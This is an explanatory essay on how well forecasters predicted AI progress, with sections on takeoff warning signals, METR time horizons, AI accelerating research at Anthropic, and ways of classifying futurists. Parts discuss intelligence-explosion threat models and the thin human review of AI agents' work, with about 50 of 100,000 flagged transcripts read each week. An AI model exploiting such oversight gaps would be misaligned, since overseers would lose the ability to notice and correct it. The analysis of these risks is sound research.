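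| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Four of the five benchmark results were above the forecast, two of them only slightly. This is weak evidence of bias, because if each result were equally likely to fall above or below the forecast, at least four of the five would fall on the same side 37.5% of the time.

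These forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030, so they may have been less surprised by fast progress than the superforecasters of 2022. But those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later.

### Trends and judgement

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the 38 questions suited such rules because they were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The result also covers much more than AI, so it doesn't show that extending a trend works best for AI in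 particular.

The 2025 survey gives some reasons for the human forecasters' errors. On Cybench, some participants ignored the existing trend because the tasks looked hard. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because such scores would suggest that their models could help with cyberattacks. On SWE-bench, participants reasoned that scores rise quickly once they start climbing and that companies were training their models specifically for the test. Epoch AI finds these arguments sensible, but the score was still seven points below the forecast.

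Following the trend didn't help much with revenue either. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, as the companies' combined revenue was already running at about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Tripling that would have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

Forecasters sometimes have no trend to extend. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while two other leading models reached about 21%. A forecaster in October 2025 would have had only the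 2.5% figure to work with, and it was compatible both with the benchmark staying hard for a decade and with AI succeeding on about 40% of projects a year later.

### The Riemann hypothesis, 33 years early

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress through "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. They argue that people can forecast grind reasonably well, as managers do when they estimate how long a project will take, but that insight is much harder to forecast. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. They take its age as a hint that mathematicians are probably not about to solve it.

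Late in 2025, the median date that 21 forecasters on Metaculus gave for a solution was still December 2059. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to find a proof and announced it on 20 November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

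In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. It showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down, with quantities such as velocity becoming infinite. On Metaculus, 61 forecasters had put the next solution to any of the problems in September 2031. The solution came five years earlier than they predicted, though they had given a 25% chance that it would come before October 2028.

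In 2025, the expert panel's median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or contribute substantially to a solution, by 2040. This forecast is harder to fault because a solution in 2026 is compatible with it. But the experts disagreed a great deal, with a quarter putting the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

Forecasters could have extended either of two trends. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years, which suggests about a 4% chance of a solution in any given year. AI's record in mathematics suggested much faster progress, since systems had gone from 2% to 41% on FrontierMath in about a year and reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad. The second trend turned out to be the better guide, but forecasters could not have used it to calculate what score would correspond to solving a Millennium problem.

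The exact date also depended on rivalry between companies. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges* that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem only after hearing rumours that Anthropic was about to solve it. OpenAI then used up to 10,000 AI agents at once, at an estimated cost of between $2 million and $22.5 million. If companies can now buy attempts on this scale, solving some problems that used to require an insight may now depend more on the amount of work put in. Forecasters would then need to predict when a company will pay for an attempt, as well as how difficult the mathematics is.

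Small differences in wording matter here too. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires that an AI solve a Millennium problem on its own and that the proof be published in a peer-reviewed journal. A computer-checked proof that a mathematician found with Claude doesn't obviously meet those conditions. Late in 2025, the 20 forecasters who had answered the question had a median date of June 2035.

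### Money and public opinion

In the 2025 survey, forecasts of AI's effects on the world were much less accurate than most of the benchmark forecasts. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its median forecast. These errors went in opposite directions, so the participants were not simply too excited about AI or too sceptical of it. OpenAI also raised its rating of how much its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which the participants had given only a 30% chance of happening.

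Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do better on benchmarks partly because they have better data to extend. But benchmarks are not always easier to forecast than economic effects. Prieto found that forecasters in the Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmark scores but only slightly overestimated economic indicators, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. Benchmarks are probably easier to forecast over one year if forecasters have a recent score to start from.

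People also take time to put a new AI capability to use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewee compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because each new use has to get through regulation, city by city. Someone who predicted a capability correctly could still be wrong by years about when its effects would appear. The strong revenue growth is a reason not to assume the delay is always long.

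Most of the panel's economic forecasts have yet to resolve. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel came to expect larger effects. On a ten-point scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8, the average forecast of AI's importance by 2040 rose 0.2 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters.

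### How fast is AI 2027 coming true?

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the numerical predictions in the AI 2027 scenario with events and concludes that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI systems scored 85% on SWE-bench by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario, but its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

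The overall figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, so the project averaged by category to keep them from dominating. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For the time horizon, the pace was 104% using a central run of the original model, or 66% using the project's published graph, which contained an error.

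By mid-2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The new estimate left out some old predictions, including predictions of mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been too high, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress had sped up relative to the scenario. The group's largest error was predicting that public attention to AI would rise, which it had not done in the survey the group used. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this. Its description of early 2026, when AI was to automate much of programming, held up well.

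The group graded its own work, and readers questioned some of the results. One objected that the scenario had companies updating their models "frequently" without stating how often, which makes the prediction hard to prove wrong. Another had independently judged the scenario somewhat slow but good, and would have given it 75 to 80%.

Other forecasters' records are hard to compare with this one. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts since 2018. Without a probability for each forecast, nobody can tell whether this 48% hit rate is good, since bold predictions should fail more often than safe ones. *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades a 2024 essay of the same name that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track and one, that open-source models would fade, clearly wrong. The other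 four were still open or too early to grade.

The AI Futures Project also uses its grade to adjust its dates. At 65% of the original pace, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The adjustment assumes that the later part of the scenario is off by about the same factor as the earlier part. But the graded predictions mostly describe ordinary growth in revenue, computing power and test scores, while the takeoff depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Progress lagged the scenario most on this speed-up, mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate for early 2025.

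### Forecasts that have not resolved

A sceptic can reply that none of this tests forecasts of a takeoff. The resolved questions cover a few years in which people still directed AI research, and most concern the next step in a process already under way. The 2022 tournament supports this objection. Its organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to identify whose long-term forecasts to trust, but they found almost no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about any of the long-term risks.

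In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%. Both figures are probably too low, because both groups underestimated AI's test scores in their short-term forecasts, the superforecasters more so. But we can't calculate from those errors how far off the long-term forecasts are, since someone can be wrong about how soon AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right about how long it will take to replace an office worker.

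The average expert on the panel in 2025 gave a 28% chance to a scenario in which AI would stay close to its 2025 abilities until 2030. The proofs of 2026 are very hard to reconcile with that scenario. Anyone who still expects slow progress needs a reason to think that progress will slow from here, or that abilities like these matter less than they appear to.

More benchmark results may not settle the second of these disagreements. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ largely over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI, so both could forecast next year's scores correctly and still disagree about takeoff. Researchers need questions that the two would answer differently, such as how much AI speeds up research inside the companies that build it.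 The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to ask the expert panel about this, and designed one wave of questions around the possibility of an intelligence explosion, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

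## Measurements that could reveal the start of a takeoff

Someone might notice a takeoff beginning even if nobody can predict its date. Ecologists and climate scientists have studied a similar problem in lakes, fisheries and ocean currents by looking for changes in how these systems behave before a sudden shift. AI researchers mostly measure the pace of progress directly.

### Slow recovery near a tipping point

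A tipping point is a threshold past which a system moves to a different state by itself. A shallow lake can stay clear for years while fertiliser washes into it, then suddenly turn murky. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues, explains why observers may detect such a shift beforehand. Close to some thresholds, the forces that return a system to its usual state weaken, so it takes longer to recover from storms and other shocks.

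Suppose a fraction *a* of any disturbance remains after a month, and each month adds a random shock with a variance of 1. The variance of the lake's murkiness is then 1/(1 − a²), and the correlation between one month and the next is *a*. If *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.3 to 5.3, although the shocks are no larger. Someone who knew nothing about the lake's chemistry could in principle see the rise in both variance and correlation.

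Studies of past collapses can make these signals look more reliable than they are. For *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations in unchanging conditions, and some collapsed by chance. When they examined only the populations that collapsed, they often found the supposed warning signals, because a run of bad luck looks much like slow recovery. Researchers who choose historical cases because a collapse occurred risk the same mistake.

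Short records are another problem. With 20 observations and a true *a* of 0.5, the estimate could easily fall between about 0.1 and 0.9.

Even a genuine signal may not give a useful date. One study extrapolated the slowing recovery from disturbances of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, and expected the currents to collapse around the middle of this century. *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (Ben-Yami et al., 2024) varied the assumptions and the reconstructions of past sea temperatures, and got dates from 2050 to 8065.

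### Does a research loop slow down first?

These signals appear in systems that return to a steady state. AI capability has no steady state because it keeps growing, but its growth rate can have one. In the standard equation for research, λ describes how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose a company's human staff grows at a steady rate n, and each 1% gain in software efficiency adds φ% to total research labour, because AI systems do part of the work. The growth rate of efficiency then settles at:

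settled growth rate = λn / (β − λφ)

If AI contributes nothing, φ is zero. If the extra AI labour offsets half of the growing difficulty of finding ideas, growth settles at twice its original rate, and if it offsets three quarters, at four times. Once it offsets all of the difficulty, growth keeps accelerating.

After a shock, growth returns to its settled rate at a speed that depends on λn but not on φ. If λ is 1 and staff grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, as at leading laboratories, about 63% of a small disturbance fades within 14 months, whether AI does none of the research or nearly enough to cross the threshold. In this model, therefore, recovery doesn't slow down as the threshold approaches. Only the pace of progress would rise, so someone looking for rising autocorrelation would get no warning.

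A faster pace is an ambiguous sign, however. If new AI tools doubled the speed of research once and then never improved, growth would double immediately and fall back over the next year or two as ideas got harder to find. For the first few months, this would look the same as the start of a takeoff.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with 50% probability. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of their successful attempts as each task's length. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve to their success rates and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

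An AI system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

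*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The longest horizon in the 2025 paper was about 110 minutes, which is about 4.4 doublings short of a 40-hour week.

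In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's judgement that the model could work for "at least" 16 hours. Tests can't establish an upper limit for a model that passes nearly all of them, so a sudden acceleration at that point could have gone unseen.

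METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). AI systems did much worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The AI systems were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for takeoff because choosing what to investigate may be one of the last parts of research that AI can take over.

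The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the time horizon also exaggerates what AI can do in ordinary research. He compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, they would not affect the doubling time. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, METR's tasks will overstate the pace of progress as well as its level.

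### The same progress on different scales

A time horizon that doubles every few months grows exponentially in hours but linearly on a logarithmic scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index is closer to a logarithmic scale, so exponential growth in software efficiency looks linear on it. Whether progress is "accelerating" therefore depends on which quantity one expects to grow steadily.

Hours of human work are also an uneven scale for measuring AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to see how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI system that improved steadily would pass through the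 flat stretch quickly, so its time horizon would seem to accelerate and then slow down.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every task really took people twice as long as METR estimated, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed doubling times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the times for those tasks too short compared with the rest and could distort the doubling time.

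The choice of scale can even produce a singularity from steady progress. Suppose an AI system makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate while it works. Its 50% time horizon is then 0.69 divided by that rate. At 4 fatal mistakes per 100 hours, the horizon is 17 hours. At 3, 2 and 1, it is 23, 35 and 69 hours, and at zero it is infinite. The mistake rate falls by the same amount at each step, including the last. This supports Ord's point that an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kind of task METR uses, which is mostly well-specified software work.

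One way to compare growth curves is to see which best predicts data it was not fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. On its own index, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024. AI did very little AI research then, so a feedback loop can't explain the acceleration. Progress can almost double in speed without a takeoff, so observers need to know the cause of an acceleration as well as its size.

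### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to establish how fast the company's AI development was progressing and why. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

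The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is only 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

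A single large improvement could produce part of this result. Anthropic's Mythos models scored well above its earlier ones, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that they may simply be larger, in which case later progress could slow again. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the data well. Growth is faster than before on either reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a jump alone could explain the results of the public models, but that the results of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

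According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

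Outsiders can't check the most important of these judgements. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR's account is more credible because it took no payment from Anthropic and was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted. But METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence that the pace has increased is therefore much stronger than the public evidence that AI caused the increase.

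If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If only the software part speeds up, it has to go two to three times as fast for progress as a whole to double.
2. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of four to nine.
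3. Ideas get harder to find sooner when progress is faster, so sustaining the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but self-reports are hard to convert into estimates of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers the possibility that Anthropic expects progress to double only when staff report a fortyfold gain, and asks the company to explain its reasoning. In a broader survey of AI users by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Counts of code are also hard to convert into progress. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents more than doubled researchers'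 output, but only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling of the pace doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. In the growth formula, a doubled pace could also mean that the loop has settled halfway to the threshold, or that a one-off gain hasn't faded yet. To tell these cases apart, forecasters would need to know whether AI's contribution to research is still growing, and how fast.

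### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause.

In the public version of a report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold.

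On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed it.

The estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so no measurement could show exactly when the company passed 2. Including expectations lets a company act before the acceleration arrives, which is useful if it might arrive quickly. But the announcement is then partly a forecast, and outsiders can't verify it by looking at current models.

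### From 1% to 26% in five months

A more direct indicator is how much of the research AI already does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Chan et al.) reports that in March 2026, AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development with people supervising only in broad terms. By August the share was 26%. The paper proposes this share as a public measure, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

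Anthropic calculated the share by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorting them into categories, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI led 26% of the work and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%, but none of the work was fully autonomous. By May, AI was writing over 80% of the company's approved code. Any of these figures could be described as "the share of research done by AI".

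The share of tasks that AI leads doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, research would be only 35% faster. AI's help with tasks it doesn't lead would raise that figure, while the time people spend checking its work would lower it. Because Claude rated its own company's use of Claude, independent ratings of the same tasks would be valuable.

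The two published values are compatible with very different futures. If the share grew linearly, it would gain five percentage points a month, pass 50% in January 2027 and reach 100% that November. If it grew exponentially, it would nearly double every month and reach 100% in October 2026. If it followed an S-curve, it would pass 50% in October 2026 and 90% in January 2027. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Monthly figures would soon show which curve fits best, provided that Anthropic kept the same task list and rating method.

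### What companies could report

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard indicators, because companies use the most relevant AI systems internally before the public sees them. Existing rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what to report. The table combines their proposals with Ord's suggestion that companies report generation times.

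| Data from companies | What the data would help settle |
|---|---|
| Generation time, from one AI system to the successor it helps to build | Whether the feedback loop is still getting shorter, or has reached a minimum that would limit further acceleration |
| Spending on staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers | Whether returns to research effort (r) are above 1, with measured effort in place of counts of published authors |
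| Computing power that experiments need as training runs grow | Whether a shortage of chips would stop an explosion based on software alone |
| Research tasks that still need people, and how long they take | Whether human work is becoming the main bottleneck |
| Share of research contributions that AI produces | How far automation has gone, and whether it is still spreading |
| Gains in software efficiency, including unreleased models | Whether progress has sped up for reasons other than more computing power |
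| Procedures for overseeing AI systems, and incidents | Whether people could still notice and correct a research process that was going wrong |

Generation time would be particularly useful because companies can record it without deciding how to measure intelligence. They would still have to agree on what counts as a new generation, since smaller updates and better tools can improve a model between major releases.

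Oversight data show how much of the research people still see, though they don't reveal a takeoff by themselves. At Anthropic, automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority, according to IT之家. If the number of transcripts grew tenfold while the number of reviews stayed the same, people would see a much smaller share of the work just as it was speeding up.

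Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations continuing access to its systems and data. One-off investigations may be too slow, because a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 60% during an eleven-week assessment like METR's.

Even continuous measurements take time to show an acceleration clearly. On the index that METR used, dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Doubling the pace therefore adds only a little over one point a month, while Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is about seven points wide. The extra progress would take roughly three months to exceed half of that range, and establishing its cause would take longer.

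## How classifications of futurists go wrong

Commentators often explain disagreements about takeoff by sorting people into camps, such as believers and sceptics, or supporters of fast and slow takeoff. Most of these camps combine several questions about the future under one label, and a person's answer to one question is often a poor guide to their answers to the others.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

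The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published one of the best-known classifications in a 2007 post for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He divided discussion of the Singularity into three schools and gave each a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart |
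| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally intelligent mind could know what a superhuman one would do, so nobody can predict what follows | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until progress reaches physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

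The third school's strong claim describes a chain reaction. If each improvement triggers 1.1 others, the fiftieth round contains more than a hundred improvements. If each triggers 0.9, the rounds shrink and total only ten improvements. The threshold, at which each improvement triggers exactly one other, is much the same as r = 1 in the later models of AI research.

According to Yudkowsky, the three core claims support each other, but the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, extending Moore's law to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out any such prediction. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, under which progress would by then be much faster than Moore's law. Yudkowsky complained that people kept mashing the three schools together into "Singularity paste".

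### Sandberg's nine meanings

A longer list comes from Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the term, three of which match Yudkowsky's schools. The other six are:

- technology that speeds up its own development
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a shift to a new form of organisation
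- a crisis brought on by growing complexity
- the inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down
- infinite progress in a finite time, which hardly anyone considers plausible

Some meanings of "singularity" are nearly opposites. Sandberg lists Modis, who expects the pace of change to fall, as a proponent of the inflexion point. Modis and Kurzweil could therefore both say that a singularity is near, but Modis would mean that change is about to slow down and Kurzweil that it will keep accelerating.

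Sandberg also separates two questions that apply to any of the nine. A singularity may be local, if one AI system or a small group pulls ahead, or global, if the whole economy changes. It may also be fast or slow, on timescales ranging from those of computers to those of history.

One of the models Sandberg reviews shows that progress can seem sudden without accelerating. Suppose human intelligence stays at 10 on some scale, while machine intelligence starts at 0 and rises by one point a year. People are bad at noticing differences between levels of intelligence far below their own, so suppose a machine's apparent intelligence grows exponentially with its score. Machines then seem 5% as intelligent as humans in year 7, 37% in year 9, 100% in year 10 and 272% in year 11. To most observers this would look like an explosion, even though the machines improved at a constant rate.

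### What "slow takeoff" means

The usual labels for takeoff speed come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which classifies takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries.

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, used "slow takeoff" differently in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). In his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, while the world economy now grows by about 3%. Christiano's slow takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

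Christiano argued that before incredibly powerful AI arrives, very powerful AI will already be having large effects. A slow takeoff in this sense brings change sooner than a fast one. Suppose two paths both lead to superintelligence in 2035. Between 2030 and 2034, world output might double on the slow path but grow by about 13% on the fast one, with almost all of the change still to come.

The two sets of labels can't be translated directly into each other. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in three years, Bostrom would call the takeoff moderate. Christiano might call it slow or fast, depending on how much the economy had grown beforehand. Neither set of labels indicates when the takeoff would begin. Someone who concludes from an expert's prediction of a "slow takeoff" that there is plenty of time to prepare may have misunderstood the forecast.

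### AI 2027 and "normal technology"

Many people now frame the debate as a contrast between two publications from April 2025. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI progress accelerates sharply once AI systems automate AI research. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to spread gradually.

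In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis that a long chain of causes lies between a new AI capability and its effects on society. A company has to turn a model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change. Each step has its own speed limit. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

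At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor and an AI 2027 author spent two days with others searching for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. In November, Narayanan, Kapoor and three AI 2027 authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which sets out eleven points of agreement.

Much of the five authors' agreement depends on what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. All five accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. They expected AI to match human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but none would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at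 the end of 2029.

AI 2027 predicts that strong AGI will follow from automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor instead think it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of progress.

Two opposing groups can also be wrong together. The joint statement says that in early 2029 AI systems will probably not be able to discover new science independently. About a year later, a mathematician used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not work alone, and mathematics is only one part of science, but this result is hard to reconcile with what all five authors expected. Someone who assumed that every reasonable opinion lay between the two camps would have been unprepared for it.

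### Where opponents part ways

All of these schemes come from people who read the debate and sorted it themselves. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) uses a more systematic method to find where opposing arguments diverge. It analyzes the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many with AI researchers and entrepreneurs. The 2026 revision covers nearly 500 episodes.

Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. They then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, which could be facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgements. Two models worked separately, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, which the models labelled optimistic, neutral or pessimistic on each relevant topic.

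The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic, except when both came from the same speaker. They used the models to assess whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions in a pair. If so, they did not count the pair as a disagreement.

| Topic | Pairs compared | Pairs that conflicted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to human existence | 9,182 | 7,526 | 82% |
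| Employment | 2,358 | 869 | 37% |
| Human relationships | 1,030 | 265 | 26% |

In most pairs of an optimist and a pessimist, then, both could be right about employment. For example, one guest might expect AI to create new kinds of work, while another expects it to widen inequality. Calling them an optimist and a pessimist wrongly implies that their claims conflict.

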